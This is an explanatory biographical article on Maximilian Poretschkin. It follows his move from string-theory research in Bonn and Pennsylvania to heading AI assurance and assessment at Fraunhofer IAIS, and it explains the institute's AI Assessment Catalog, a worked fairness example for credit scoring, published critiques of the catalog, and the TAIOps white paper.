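# Maximilian Poretschkin: career from theoretical physics to AI assurance at Fraunhofer IAIS

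## His career in official biographies

Maximilian Poretschkin is a physicist by training who heads the department "AI Assurance and Assessments" at the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (IAIS), an applied research institute in Sankt Augustin near Bonn. He and his colleagues develop methods for checking whether AI systems are reliable and meet legal requirements, and carry out these checks for companies and public authorities. They also help organisations comply with the EU AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024 and imposes duties that depend on how risky the use of a system is. Before turning to AI, Poretschkin researched string theory and then worked as a strategy consultant.

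Most public information about Poretschkin's career comes from short biographical notices. His employer, a partner institute, conference organisers and a magazine that ran his article published them, so every publisher had some tie to him. Speakers and authors also tend to supply such texts themselves. The notices are decent evidence for his job titles and the order of his posts, but weak evidence for how much his work mattered. University records and the addresses on his physics papers provide several dates missing from the notices.

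### The institute, and what it means by assurance

Fraunhofer IAIS belongs to the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a German research organisation that had 76 institutes and almost 32,000 staff in early 2025. Of its yearly volume of 3.4 billion euros, 3.0 billion came from contract research, which companies and public funders pay for project by project. According to *Intelligent Systems that Work!*, a July 2026 profile by Fraunhofer IAIS, the institute has about 350 staff, further sites in Dresden and Heilbronn, and customers in fields such as finance, health care, the car industry and the public sector.

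The terms assurance, assessment and certification recur in Poretschkin's job titles. A credit-scoring system illustrates how they differ. It uses data about an applicant to estimate how likely that person is to repay a loan. The AI Act classifies it as high-risk and permits it only under strict requirements. Poretschkin uses credit checks in banks as an example in *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?*, a post for general readers.

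AI assurance gives the bank justified confidence that its system meets stated requirements. Its engineers might check the training data for groups that past lending decisions treated unfairly, set limits on the error rate, monitor the scores once the system is running, and document all of this. An AI assessment is a structured examination of the system against stated criteria. Testers might compare error rates for different groups of applicants, review the documentation and write a report, which may well be unfavourable. Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. A bank can do years of assurance work on a system without ever applying for a certificate.

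Fraunhofer IAIS distinguishes assurance from assessment in roughly the same way. Its *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments* places assurance, which consists of technical measures and safeguards, under "implementation". It places assessment, which ends in a scientific evaluation report for the customer, under "testing". The listed services do not include certificates for AI systems, although the institute is helping to develop a voluntary quality label. In practice assurance and assessment overlap, because developers test too. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), the English edition of the institute's AI Assessment Catalog, is therefore written for developers as well as outside assessors.

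### From Bonn to Fraunhofer

Poretschkin studied in Bonn and Amsterdam. No notice dates these studies, and none names the university in Amsterdam, a city with two.

The notices also differ on what he studied. The Lamarr Institute, a machine-learning research centre of which Fraunhofer IAIS is a leading partner, lists only physics on its profile page *Maximilian Poretschkin*. Researchr's *Maximilian Poretschkin*, an undated profile on a website for academic conferences, lists physics and mathematics. So does the author notice printed with Poretschkin's *Die Europäische KI-Verordnung*, a guest article in the September 2025 issue of a magazine of the German Association of Actuaries. That notice is the most recent text with a firm date, and it is probably closest to his own account because it accompanies his article. His employer calls him a physicist with a doctorate but does not specify his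 first degree. These descriptions do not contradict each other, since "physics" may simply be the shorter version. It is not known whether mathematics was a second degree or a subsidiary subject.

Slides for Poretschkin's March 2013 talk, *Refined BPS invariants of del Pezzo and half K3 manifolds*, place him at the Bethe Center for Theoretical Physics in Bonn. The University of Bonn accepted his doctoral thesis in string theory on 22 August 2014, and its library published it on 31 March 2015 as *Calculating Corrections in F-Theory from Refined BPS Invariants and Backreacted Geometries*. The university files the thesis under physics, while the Lamarr Institute describes the doctorate as one in mathematical physics, which also fits a thesis in string theory.

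According to the Researchr profile, he also received an award for the best dissertation at the University of Bonn in 2015. The award does not appear in the other notices or in his employer's announcement of his promotion, where one would expect to find it. It may well be genuine, but the only source so far is this one profile, whose date is unknown.

His next post was a postdoctoral one at the University of Pennsylvania in Philadelphia, and his physics papers help date it. *F-Theory Vacua with Z_3 Gauge Symmetry* (Cvetič, Donagi and colleagues, 2015) gives the university's physics department as his address in February 2015, so he had moved to the United States before the Bonn library published his thesis. *Type II String Theory on Calabi-Yau Manifolds with Torsion* (Braun, Cvetič and colleagues, 2017) still lists the department in February 2017, so the post lasted at least about two years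 if it ran without a break. The later paper has a private e-mail address for him, where the earlier one had a university address. This faintly hints that he had left by then or was about to, since physicists often publish work from a post after they have moved on.

He then joined Bain & Company, an international strategy consultancy. Researchr lists him as a "consultant" there and the Lamarr Institute calls the period a "stint", but no public account gives his dates, office or clients. If he held one post at a time, the other dates in his career place the job between early 2017 and the end of 2018, so he probably spent less than two years there. Researchr mentions Bain before Pennsylvania, which could mislead readers about the order. The Lamarr Institute and Fraunhofer IAIS both put Pennsylvania first, and the papers support that order.

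None of these texts includes his reason for leaving physics. The academic job market in string theory is notoriously small, but citing that as his reason would be a guess.

The Lamarr Institute says he began his research at Fraunhofer IAIS in 2018. In February 2025, his employer wrote that he had been there for six years, which suggests a 2019 start. Both statements are true if he started after mid-February 2018 and his employer counted only completed years, so the 2018 date can be kept.

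He has also had some link to the University of Bonn in these years. *Symposium on Scaling AI Assessments* (Görge, Haedecke and colleagues), the proceedings of a 2024 meeting in Cologne that he co-edited, lists the university as his second affiliation, as does Researchr. The nature of the link is unclear. It may reflect only Fraunhofer IAIS's close cooperation with the university in research and teaching. The notices mention no professorship or other named post.

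### One job with several names

It is also unclear when Poretschkin first led a team. The earliest dated title is from 3 April 2023, when Fraunhofer (2023) quoted him in a press release as "Head of safe AI and AI certification". His Researchr profile has almost the same wording, so it probably dates from around that time.

Exactly a year later, Fraunhofer IAIS's *Lösungen für leistungsfähige und vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), a release for the Hannover Messe industrial fair, called him "Teamleiter KI-Absicherung und Zertifizierung" (team leader for AI assurance and certification). The difference from his title in the earlier release probably reflects translation rather than a loss of rank. Metrology News, a trade publication, ran an English version of his statement for the same fair and called him "Head of AI Assurance and Certification" where the German has "Teamleiter".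 "Absicherung", literally "safeguarding", has no settled English equivalent, and "safe AI" and "assurance" both look like attempts to translate it. If so, he held the same job, as a team leader, from 2023 at the latest until early 2025.

### The department of 2025

Poretschkin became head of Fraunhofer IAIS's new sixth department, "AI Assurance and Assessments", on 17 February 2025. The institute's announcement, *Künstliche Intelligenz vertrauenswürdig und zuverlässig gestalten* (2025), credited him with having built it up. Stefan Wrobel, the institute's director, said that the department brought together know-how that had grown over years, so it was presumably an enlargement of the team Poretschkin already led, although the institute did not say this explicitly. It published no figures for the department's staff or budget.

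Poretschkin described the department's task as operationalising "the entire value chain for trustworthy AI". Operationalising a requirement means turning it into something people can measure and test. The chain begins with an analysis of the standards and laws that apply to a system. It continues with governance frameworks (a company's internal rules on who decides about its AI and who is accountable for it) and technical methods for safeguarding the system. It ends with test criteria, testing tools and test automation. For the bank with its credit-scoring system, this would run from finding out which duties of the AI Act apply to having software repeat the fairness tests whenever the model changes.

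The institute named mid-sized companies, public authorities, large corporations, and testing, inspection and certification firms as clients. Help with the AI Act and company governance was to be an important part of the offer. The department employs both lawyers and computer scientists, which suits work that involves legal texts and measurement. Fraunhofer IAIS advertises finished and current projects, including a comparison of AI risk frameworks for an unnamed large international company and a tool for an unnamed international technology corporation that detects and reduces bias in the text used to train language models.

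The institute's other five departments build AI applications for finance, health, media and other sectors, and the new department was to work closely with them. This is useful because people who test systems need to know how others build them. It also means the institute sells examinations of a kind of product it develops itself. Even a thorough and honest report on another department's system would not be certification, which requires an independent body.

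In the announcement, which was also advertising, Fraunhofer IAIS called its own AI Assessment Catalog "a kind of gold standard" in Germany. The notices also vary in how much of the catalog they credit to him. According to the actuaries' magazine, he developed one of the first such catalogs, while Researchr credits the research project behind it. The catalog has fourteen authors, with his name listed first.

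With the new department, "assessments" replaced "certification" in his title. The institute gave no reason, but the new word matches the examinations it sells, which end in a report.

### His position in 2026

The institute's services page listed him as Head of Department in May 2026, the most recent first-hand confirmation of his post. *Trustworthy AI Operations*, a February 2026 white paper by Fink, Helmer and colleagues, lists him without a title among its Fraunhofer IAIS authors.

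The Lamarr Institute's profile of him is out of date. In July 2026 it still listed him as leader of the team "AI assurance and certification", but the institute had used the same wording in December 2024, two months before Fraunhofer IAIS announced the department, so the listing doesn't indicate a demotion. His employer's page is the better source for his current title, while the Lamarr profile remains the best source for the year he joined.

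The evidence for the second half of 2026 is indirect. AI & Data Summit's speaker notice for a Berlin conference, *Fabian Malms*, describes Malms as a project manager in the department "AI Assurance and Assessments". Malms's talk, *From AI Act to AI Operations*, was on the programme for 23 September 2026, so the department evidently still existed under that name then. The notice does not name the department's head.

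Malms also leads "Certified AI", a project that Researchr highlights in its account of Poretschkin's work. A department head would normally delegate individual projects to his staff, so Malms's role is no reason to think that Poretschkin had moved on.

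## His doctorate and research in string theory

The string theorist Albrecht Klemm supervised Poretschkin's 2014 Bonn thesis, *Calculating Corrections in F-Theory from Refined BPS Invariants and Backreacted Geometries*, and was its first examiner. Stefan Förste was the second examiner.

In his acknowledgements, Poretschkin thanks three organisations. The Deutsche Telekom Stiftung, a foundation of the German telephone company, sponsored his doctorate, and the Bonn-Cologne graduate school for physics (BCGS) covered part of the cost. The Studienstiftung des deutschen Volkes, a national scholarship foundation, provided summer academies and seminars rather than money. His liaison lecturer there had looked after him since he began university, so he had probably been one of its scholars since early in his studies.

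The thesis is based on two joint papers: Grimm, Klevers and Poretschkin (2012), *Fluxes and Warping for Gauge Couplings in F-theory*, and Huang, Klemm and Poretschkin (2013), *Refined stable pair invariants for E-, M- and [p,q]-strings*.

### Strings, hidden dimensions and F-theory

String theory, which no experiment has confirmed, proposes that the smallest building blocks of nature are vibrating strings rather than points. Different vibrations correspond to different particles, including the graviton, the carrier of gravity. Including gravity is much of the theory's appeal, since the standard methods of quantum physics break down when physicists apply them to it.

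The equations of string theory require ten dimensions, but we see only four (three of space and one of time). String theorists usually suppose that the other six are curled up too small to detect, typically in a shape called a Calabi-Yau manifold. Such a shape preserves some supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry between the particles of matter and the carriers of forces. The details of the shape help determine which particles and forces exist in the four large dimensions. Physicists can therefore turn questions about physics into questions about geometry, as Poretschkin does in most of his papers.

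The string coupling, $g_s$, describes how likely a string is to split in two. When it is small, physicists can calculate by adding up smaller and smaller corrections, but this method fails at large coupling because the corrections stop shrinking. F-theory is a formulation of Type IIB string theory that remains usable at large coupling. It combines the coupling with another field, $C_0$, into a single complex number, $\tau = C_0 + i/g_s$, and treats $\tau$ as the shape of a torus (the surface of a doughnut) attached to every point of space-time. The coupling can then vary from place to place, and the torus changes shape with it. The torus pinches at the location of a 7-brane, an object that extends in seven dimensions of space and can carry forces like those of particle physics.

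Even so, physicists can compute few things exactly at strong coupling. Among them are BPS states, named after Bogomol'nyi, Prasad and Sommerfield. Supersymmetry protects these states from decaying as the coupling grows, so physicists can count them at weak coupling, where the calculation is easier, and the count still holds at strong coupling. But if the shape of the hidden dimensions also changes, some BPS states can decay, and only a count that adds some states and subtracts others is sure to stay the same.

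A BPS particle can arise when a membrane wraps around a closed surface, such as a sphere, inside the hidden dimensions. Mathematicians call these surfaces complex curves. Counting the particles then amounts to counting curves, which mathematicians were doing long before string theory existed.

### The refined count

In five dimensions a massive particle has two spins, $j_L$ and $j_R$, where a particle in our four has one. Let $N_{j_L,j_R}$ be the number of BPS particles with a particular charge and pair of spins. The ordinary count adds these up over $j_R$:

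$$n_{j_L} = \sum_{j_R} (-1)^{2j_R}(2j_R+1)\,N_{j_L,j_R}$$

The sum removes one of the spins, and its alternating signs make some states cancel. A refined count keeps every $N_{j_L,j_R}$ separate. In the first part of the thesis, Poretschkin computed these numbers for Calabi-Yau spaces built on del Pezzo surfaces or the half K3 surface.

He used two methods. The first relies on mirror symmetry, in which two different Calabi-Yau spaces give the same physics, so a hard counting problem on one becomes an easier calculation on the other. A set of equations then gives the answer step by step, except for an unknown piece at each step, which he fixed using the known behaviour near a singular point. The second method starts with the half K3 and uses a separate set of equations. The del Pezzo results follow when certain curves in the half K3 shrink away.

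The two methods gave the same numbers where both applied. This was a useful check because neither method was fully proven. The mirror method's equations lacked a rigorous derivation, and Poretschkin and his co-authors had themselves proposed the key equation for the half K3. An error in either would probably have caused a mismatch in the long tables of whole numbers.

### How 252 splits

The thesis makes three contributions to F-theory, the first of which is a count of the states of the E-string. In M-theory, an eleven-dimensional theory that may unify the different string theories, a membrane can stretch between a brane and a wall at the edge of space. The membrane's edge on the wall looks like a string, called the E-string. As the brane approaches the wall, the string loses its tension and a tower of massless particles appears. Physicists normally derive how particles behave from a formula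 called a Lagrangian. Nobody had one for these particles, so counting was one of the few ways to learn about them.

The wall has a symmetry called E8, the largest of the five exceptional symmetry groups. A symmetry sorts states into families whose members it can turn into one another, and E8 allows only certain family sizes, starting with 1, 248 and 3,875. Earlier calculations had given 252 for the first level of the tower and −9,252 for the second. Neither is an allowed size, and a negative number cannot be a plain count of particles.

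Huang and colleagues found that the first level consists of 248 states with spins (0, 0) and one state with spins (½, ½). A spin *j* has 2*j* + 1 possible orientations, so the single state counts 2 × 2 = 4 times:

248 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 252

The 248 is the smallest E8 family with more than one member, and the remaining 4 are the four spin orientations of a single E8-neutral state. Physicists had already inferred this split by other means, so at the first level the refined count mainly confirmed it.

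It was more informative at the second level. There, Poretschkin lists 3,876 states with spins (0, ½), 248 with spins (½, 1) and one with spins (1, 3/2). Counting orientations again gives

3,876 × 2 + 248 × 6 + 1 × 12 = 9,252

The minus sign comes from the factor $(-1)^{2(j_L+j_R)}$, which is negative for all three sets of spins. The 3,876 also fits E8, since it is the sum of 3,875 and 1, which are both dimensions of E8 representations.

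The calculation applies when the del Pezzo surface is large, but the particles become massless only when it shrinks to a point, and some of them might not survive that change. Huang and colleagues argued that the spectrum is the same in both cases because of a special property of E8, but they acknowledged that the stability of the states was not entirely clear.

### The other two contributions

The second contribution concerns [*p*,*q*]-strings, which are bound states of the ordinary string and another one-dimensional object in Type IIB theory. They help generate the forces on 7-branes at strong coupling. Poretschkin proposed that the refined numbers count these strings too. His main evidence was again the 248, which splits into 240 + 8, as the force carriers of an E8 symmetry should. The proposal is more tentative than the E-string result, and he wrote that matching the spins to the strings'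 physical properties needed further analysis.

The third contribution, from the 2012 paper, concerns the strength of the force on a stack of 7-branes and does not use the refined count. Theorists already knew how flux, a generalised magnetic field in the hidden dimensions, corrects this strength at weak coupling. F-theory easily reproduced only the leading term, which depends on the volume the branes wrap.

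Grimm, Klevers and Poretschkin therefore calculated how the flux bends the geometry around it, using a simplified model of the region near the branes. The bending produced the missing correction, along with further terms that matter as the coupling grows. The real part of their answer agreed with the known result, but the formula for the imaginary part contained an extra factor of 3. Poretschkin attributed this factor to terms left out of the calculation, which he expected to cancel it.

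### Discrete symmetries at Pennsylvania

*Direct Integration for Mirror Curves of Genus Two* (February 2015) took up a problem from the thesis, extending the mirror method from curves with one hole to curves with two. The rest of Poretschkin's work at the University of Pennsylvania was mostly about symmetries. He wrote four papers there with the physicist Mirjam Cvetič. Ron Donagi, who worked in both mathematics and physics, co-wrote two of them, and the mathematician Antonella Grassi co-wrote the other two. Denis Klevers, with whom Poretschkin had shared an office in Bonn, also co-wrote two.

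An equilateral triangle looks the same only after a third of a turn or a multiple of it, whereas a circle looks the same after any turn. The triangle's rotational symmetry is discrete, and physicists call it Z3. Discrete symmetries are useful in particle physics because many supersymmetric theories would otherwise let protons decay far too quickly. Theorists also have reasons to think that in a theory of quantum gravity a discrete symmetry must be a gauge symmetry, for instance the remnant of a broken continuous one. String theorists therefore look for the origin of discrete symmetries in the hidden geometry.

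In F-theory, a discrete symmetry can come from the tori. Usually a single point can be marked on every torus so that the marks join up smoothly across space. In some geometries this is impossible, and the best alternative is to mark three points that trade places as one moves around, which gives a Z3 symmetry. In their February 2015 paper, Cvetič and colleagues studied a case where one F-theory model corresponds to three M-theory models. Each of the three needed its own curve inside a pinched torus, but the torus seemed to contain only two. They found the third by smoothing the geometry in two different ways. One showed two of the curves, and the other showed the third but hid one of the first two. A separate curve count agreed. *TASI Lectures on Abelian and Discrete Symmetries in F-theory* (2018) noted that explicit constructions of this kind had still gone no higher than order three.

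The two papers with Grassi compare F-theory with the heterotic string, another version of string theory that describes the same physics in very different terms. In *Origin of Abelian Gauge Symmetries in Heterotic/F-theory Duality*, Cvetič, Grassi and colleagues (2015) found that one type of F-theory geometry could correspond to three different heterotic mechanisms for producing a continuous symmetry. In *Discrete Symmetries in Heterotic/F-theory Duality and Mirror Symmetry*, Cvetič, Grassi and Poretschkin (2016) extended the comparison to discrete symmetries of order two and three. Their work depends on two conjectures that they supported with examples but did not prove.

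The clearest single result is in the 2017 paper by Braun and colleagues, who gave the first explicit example of a Type IIB model on a Calabi-Yau space with a non-Abelian discrete gauge symmetry. "Non-Abelian" means that the order of operations matters. A square shows the effect: flip it across its vertical axis and then across a diagonal, and the result is a quarter turn. Do the flips in the opposite order and it is a quarter turn the other way. The two outcomes differ by a half turn. The symmetries in the paper obey a rule of the same form,

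$$T_1T_2 = T_3^{M}\,T_2T_1$$

where $T_1$ and $T_2$ play the part of the flips and $T_3$ that of the half turn. The whole number $M$ depends on the geometry. If it is zero, the order makes no difference.

Earlier theorists had worked out that a suitable geometry must have torsion, which roughly means that it contains loops that cannot shrink to a point when followed once but can when followed several times. A certain product of torsion elements must also be non-zero. The hard part was finding a Calabi-Yau space where this product could be calculated. Braun and colleagues multiplied three tori together to get a six-dimensional space, then identified points under a small group of flips and shifts that leaves no point fixed. They calculated the product on a simpler four-dimensional piece of the space, found that it was not zero, and proved that it is also non-zero on the whole space.

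### Physics and the later work

MaRDI, a German data portal for mathematics, lists seven physics papers by Poretschkin. Its dates are misleading because they appear to record when a database processed each paper. For example, it dates the 2012 paper to August 2016 and a November 2015 paper to June 2018. The papers actually date from 2012 to 2017, so they are not evidence that he was still doing string theory when he joined Fraunhofer IAIS.

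His papers and thesis clearly show his mathematical training and his close work with established physicists and mathematicians in Bonn and Pennsylvania. His own contribution is harder to judge because the papers list authors alphabetically and even the thesis draws heavily on joint work.

None of the seven papers is about machine learning. Cross-checking two methods is routine in theoretical physics, so it doesn't show that this research prepared him to test AI systems. The Lamarr Institute's biography doesn't mention a link between his physics and his work on AI, and only Poretschkin could say whether there is one.

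Poretschkin mentions one connection to commercial IT in his thesis. His mentor through the Telekom foundation, Torsten Minkwitz, ran an IT-architecture division, presumably at Deutsche Telekom. Poretschkin got to know every department of the division during an internship there, and he thanked Minkwitz for insights into the business world.

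## His work on testing AI systems

Poretschkin was working on AI testing by May 2019, when the Fraunhofer IAIS press release *Kompetenzplattform KI.NRW entwickelt mit Beteiligung des BSI einen Prüfkatalog zur Zertifizierung* announced a catalog of criteria for certifying AI and listed him among its editors. KI.NRW, a platform for bringing AI research into companies in North Rhine-Westphalia, was developing the catalog with Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI).

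The white paper *Vertrauenswürdiger Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz* laid the groundwork the same year by setting out the areas that an examination of an AI system should cover. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers wrote it together. They included Armin B. Cremers, a computer scientist with ties to both Fraunhofer IAIS and the University of Bonn, Englander, the Bonn philosopher Markus Gabriel, and Poretschkin, Michael Mock and Dirk Hecker from Fraunhofer IAIS.

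The AI Assessment Catalog followed in July 2021. Cremers and Mock were again among the authors, as were Stefan Wrobel, the institute's director, and Anna Schmitz, whose name comes second. Unlike Poretschkin's physics papers, the catalog does not list its authors alphabetically, so his first place probably means that he led the work. Poretschkin, Mock and Wrobel also explained the catalog's method in a chapter of a German book on regulating algorithms. Mock and Schmitz were the first two authors on a study of how companies should manage AI, and Schmitz, Hecker, Wrobel and Poretschkin co-wrote a 2022 article, *The Why and How of Trustworthy AI*.

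Since 2021 much of this research has taken place in ZERTIFIZIERTE KI ("Certified AI"), a KI.NRW flagship project that Fraunhofer IAIS leads and a state ministry funds. Wrobel and the BSI's president, Arne Schönbohm, signed a cooperation agreement to develop AI certification, and Fraunhofer IAIS announced the project as the first large one under that agreement. Fraunhofer IAIS (2022) described the project's goal as developing test procedures that could become standards. The partners listed in DIN's *Certified AI* include a chair of criminal law in Cologne, computer scientists and philosophers in Bonn, a chair of innovation and strategy in Aachen, and about 25 associated organisations from fields such as finance, telecommunications and chemicals. The catalog came out only months after the project's planned start, so much of the work on it must have been done before the project began.

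### What the catalog contains

The catalog has over 160 pages and, by Fink and colleagues' count, more than 200 criteria. Developers can use it to build a trustworthy system and document how they did so. Assessors can use it to check that documentation or to plan their own tests, which give more assurance than the developer's results.

Poretschkin and colleagues divide the work into four steps:

1. Analyse the risks of the application in six dimensions.
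2. Set objectives, measurable ones if possible, for reducing those risks.
3. List the measures taken to reach the objectives over the system's whole life.
4. Argue that the system has reached the objectives, including where one dimension conflicts with another.

| Dimension | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Fairness | People suffer an unjustified disadvantage, for example because the training data contains too few people like them. |
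| Autonomy and control | The system takes over decisions that people should make, or users cannot step in. |
| Transparency | Users cannot understand a result, or experts cannot reproduce it. |
| Reliability | The system makes mistakes on ordinary or slightly disturbed inputs, or misjudges how certain its answers are. |
| Safety and security | A malfunction injures someone or damages property, or an attacker manipulates the system. |
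| Data protection (privacy) | The system exposes personal data or trade secrets. |

The catalog sorts measures into four groups by where they apply. "Data" is the material the model learns from. The "AI component" is the trained model together with the steps that prepare its inputs and process its outputs. "Embedding" covers the conventional software around the AI component, and "operation" covers what happens once the system is in use. The distinction is useful because the same problem can have several remedies. If a model sometimes misses pedestrians, engineers can collect better images, retrain the model or add a separate check on its output.

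There are deliberately no universal pass marks, because a threshold that suits one use can be too strict or too lax for another. In machine translation, for example, the BLEU score compares a machine's translation with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. Germany's standardisation roadmap for AI recommended a score of at least 35 for social media posts but at least 45 for medical letters. Many other qualities have several competing measures, so developers have to choose one, set a target and justify both.

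The catalog covers only machine learning and leaves out general matters such as code quality and hardware security. It can help assessors examine several AI components one by one, but it doesn't address how they interact, which is a gap for products that chain several models. Fraunhofer IAIS offers a separate white paper on applications built with foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

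### A credit-scoring system under the catalog

Suppose an outside assessor examines a bank's credit-scoring system for fairness. The bank first fills in a short profile covering the problem the application solves, its input and output data, how far people are involved in operating it, the settings in which nobody should use it, and whether it keeps learning after its release.

The bank then rates the potential harm from unfair treatment as low, medium or high. If the rating is low, the fairness dimension needs no further examination, which is usually the case for a program that predicts machine failures in a factory. The high rating covers systems that control access to essential services, and automated lending is one of the catalog's examples.

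The next step is the risk analysis, in which the bank identifies the groups its system might disadvantage, starting with the characteristics in Germany's equal treatment law: ethnic origin, gender, religion or ideology, disability, age and sexual identity. It also has to explain which differences in treatment are acceptable. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of insurance, where age may be a fair reason for a higher premium, but gender is not an acceptable reason in car insurance.

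The bank must now define fairness as a number. The catalog lists 19 possible definitions, and the choice can decide the result. For example, 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, might apply for a loan. In group A, 800 would repay it, and in group B, 600 would. The system approves exactly those people.

One definition, group fairness, requires equal approval rates. The catalog suggests measuring unfairness as the absolute difference between the two groups:

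$$\left|\frac{800}{1000}-\frac{600}{1000}\right| = 0.20$$

Another definition, equal opportunity, compares how often the system wrongly rejects people who would have repaid. It makes no such mistake in either group:

$$\left|\frac{0}{800}-\frac{0}{600}\right| = 0$$

If the bank accepts a difference of at most 0.05, the system fails under the first definition and passes under the second. Because the system makes no errors, the bank could equalise the approval rates only by rejecting reliable borrowers or lending to people who will default. Poretschkin and colleagues anticipate this conflict between fairness and accuracy. They leave the solution to the bank but require it to justify its definition and target in writing and to explain how it dealt with conflicting definitions. Real cases are harder because a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

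The bank then documents its measures in the four groups:

- **Data:** It checks its past loans for bias and corrects them where necessary, for instance by giving some cases more weight in training.
- **AI component:** It explains how the training method supports fairness and tests the model on data that was not part of the training.
- **Embedding:** It checks what the surrounding software does with the score, such as applying a cut-off, and tests the whole application.
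- **Operation:** It monitors the fairness of decisions once the system is in use.

A model that keeps learning can pick up new biases, and a new law can make a previously acceptable difference illegal. The bank therefore also needs a process for noticing such changes and improving the system.

Finally, the assessor compares the results with the targets. A missed target must be recorded but doesn't automatically mean failure. The assessor judges whether the remaining risk is negligible, acceptable or unacceptable, and then weighs fairness against the other five dimensions.

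This flexibility lets assessors use the same procedure for a credit score and a voice assistant. But two competent assessors could choose different definitions of fairness and reach opposite verdicts on the same system. A reader could see from their written justifications why they disagreed, but couldn't use them to resolve the disagreement.

### How the catalog has fared

Most of the praise for the catalog comes from the institute that published it. In the 2025 announcement with its "gold standard" claim, Fraunhofer IAIS also said numerous companies already used the catalog to examine AI systems. Poretschkin said his team had examined many applications from different companies and industries. Neither gave a number or named a company in that announcement, so outsiders cannot check how widely companies use the catalog.

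MISSION KI is better evidence of the catalog's influence. The initiative, funded by Germany's federal digital ministry, is developing a voluntary minimum quality standard for lower-risk AI. Fraunhofer IAIS (2023) argued that a voluntary seal could fill a gap, because the AI Act regulates high-risk systems in detail but was expected to impose only transparency duties on others. According to the institute, the initiative builds on the catalog. Fraunhofer IAIS is itself a partner, so this is not an independent endorsement either, but the other partners include the consultancy PwC Germany, the engineering association VDE and the testing company TÜV AI.Lab, which have their own expertise.

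Critics see usability as the catalog's main weakness. In *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI*, Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues (2023) called it the most comprehensive guideline for trustworthy AI they knew of, but added that its size could make it cumbersome. They also objected that a developer who wants to check the training data has to look through all six dimensions, because each has its own section on data. They proposed four short documents instead, covering the use case, the data, the model and its operation, in the order in which developers work.

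Most of these critics worked at the University of Stuttgart and two Fraunhofer institutes other than Poretschkin's. They tried out their own documents on three use cases and interviewed certification experts. They did not run a comparable trial of the catalog, so their complaint about it is an informed opinion.

A team in Graz tried it out in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025). They attempted a sample certification of EmoPy, an open-source program that recognises emotions in faces, as used in the art installation *RIOT*. Visitors to *RIOT* watch a film about a riot while a webcam records their faces, and the plot changes with the emotion the program detects. The model is tiny, with fewer than 16,000 adjustable parameters. The team assumed that it sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise.

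The team collected the code, articles and videos about the system and treated them as its documentation. Where information was missing, they made assumptions, such as that the installation used an unmodified EmoPy model. They rated two dimensions, transparency and "safety and security", as low and the other four as medium. To keep the work manageable, they examined only reliability and fairness in depth.

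The system passed neither examination. On reliability, the team found that it performed well enough for its purpose but lacked complete documentation and tests of its robustness. Better testing and documentation could have made it certifiable. Fairness was a bigger problem, because the developers had not defined which groups might be at a disadvantage or how to measure that disadvantage.

Much of the difficulty came from the choice of system. Its developers had stopped working on it years earlier, and some details were no longer available, even though the lead developer answered questions. In a normal assessment, developers would fill the gaps and improve the system, but the Graz team could only record what was missing.

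Autischer and colleagues also had difficulties with the catalog itself, which contained near-duplicate questions, gave little guidance on how to answer them and took up much of their time. Its focus on documents also makes it almost unusable for a project that consists only of code. In the fairness chapter, for example, all eight measures against unfairness learned during development call for documentation, but only three call for a test. The team did value the catalog's thorough coverage, its opening overview of the system and its clear distinction between the model and the software around it.

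An abandoned art project would probably fail any serious examination, so the negative result isn't evidence against the catalog. It is even slight evidence for the catalog, since the procedure exposed a real gap in the developers' work on fairness. The complaints about usability matter more, although they come from one team that assessed one system on two dimensions and did not report how many hours it spent. The team also did not have a second group assess the same system independently. That would be the most useful next test, because the catalog leaves so many choices to the assessor.

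The time an assessment takes also limits how many systems experts can examine. Poretschkin co-edited the proceedings of the 2024 Symposium on Scaling AI Assessments, which was about this problem. "Scaling" here means moving from occasional expert examinations to large numbers of them. Shared methods and automated tests are obvious candidates for making that possible.

### Trustworthy AI Operations

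The February 2026 white paper by Fink and colleagues presents another way to reduce the effort of assessment. Companies often build AI with a routine called machine learning operations (MLOps), which covers planning, development, testing, release and monitoring. The white paper's version, Trustworthy AI Operations (TAIOps), adds trustworthiness checks to each stage so that developers produce the evidence for an assessment as they work. Poretschkin is one of the paper's eight authors, and ZERTIFIZIERTE KI funded it.

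Its documentation tools include a *system profile*, which gives a short overview of what the system does and how it works, using the questions from the catalog's AI profile. The *datasheet* describes the data, including its origin, errors and sensitive content. The *metric catalogue* is a company-wide list of suitable measurements, so each team doesn't have to search for its own and projects are easier to compare. Teams can also use some of these measurements after release, for example to detect when incoming data no longer resembles the training data.

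The fourth and most distinctive tool, the *decision record*, has ten fields, including the people involved, the question, the decision and the reasons for it. In the white paper's invented example, a team considers early in the design whether its system could disadvantage certain groups. It rates the risk as medium, decides to examine the training data and the model's outputs for bias, and links to later records on those checks. Researchers can derive the questions from assessment catalogs and assign each to the development stage where it becomes relevant.

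BITMARCK, an IT company that works for more than 80 percent of Germany's statutory health insurers, tried out the method. It handles sensitive data on millions of people, so it has strong reasons to document its AI carefully. It divided its projects into six phases, from the first idea to regular use, and teams must complete a checklist before moving to the next phase. One team tested the guide first, with close support from the people who wrote it, and other teams followed.

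BITMARCK also changed the tools. It worked with its data protection and information security departments to replace most open questions in its datasheet with checkboxes and tables. Teams can link to existing documents instead of repeating them. The data scientist Lisa Prepens said that the decision records were "enormously much work" at first and that their relevance to the project was not always clear. The records became easier in the next phase, partly because many answers built on earlier ones.

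The company's main lessons were that new teams need help at the start and regular chances to suggest improvements, and that someone from outside the team can keep discussions from getting out of hand. It also learned that teams should fill in the documents promptly, because those who wait until the end of a phase may use decision records merely to justify what they have already done. The last point matters especially to assessors, who could mistake a tidy record written afterwards for evidence of careful planning.

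Sermad Abbas, a BITMARCK employee and co-author of the white paper, wrote the BITMARCK chapter. It gives no figures on hours spent, problems found or projects improved, and does not compare the results with those of teams that worked without the guide. The chapter shows that a company could fit the method into its daily work, but it hardly supports the white paper's conclusion that TAIOps is already established as an effective framework.

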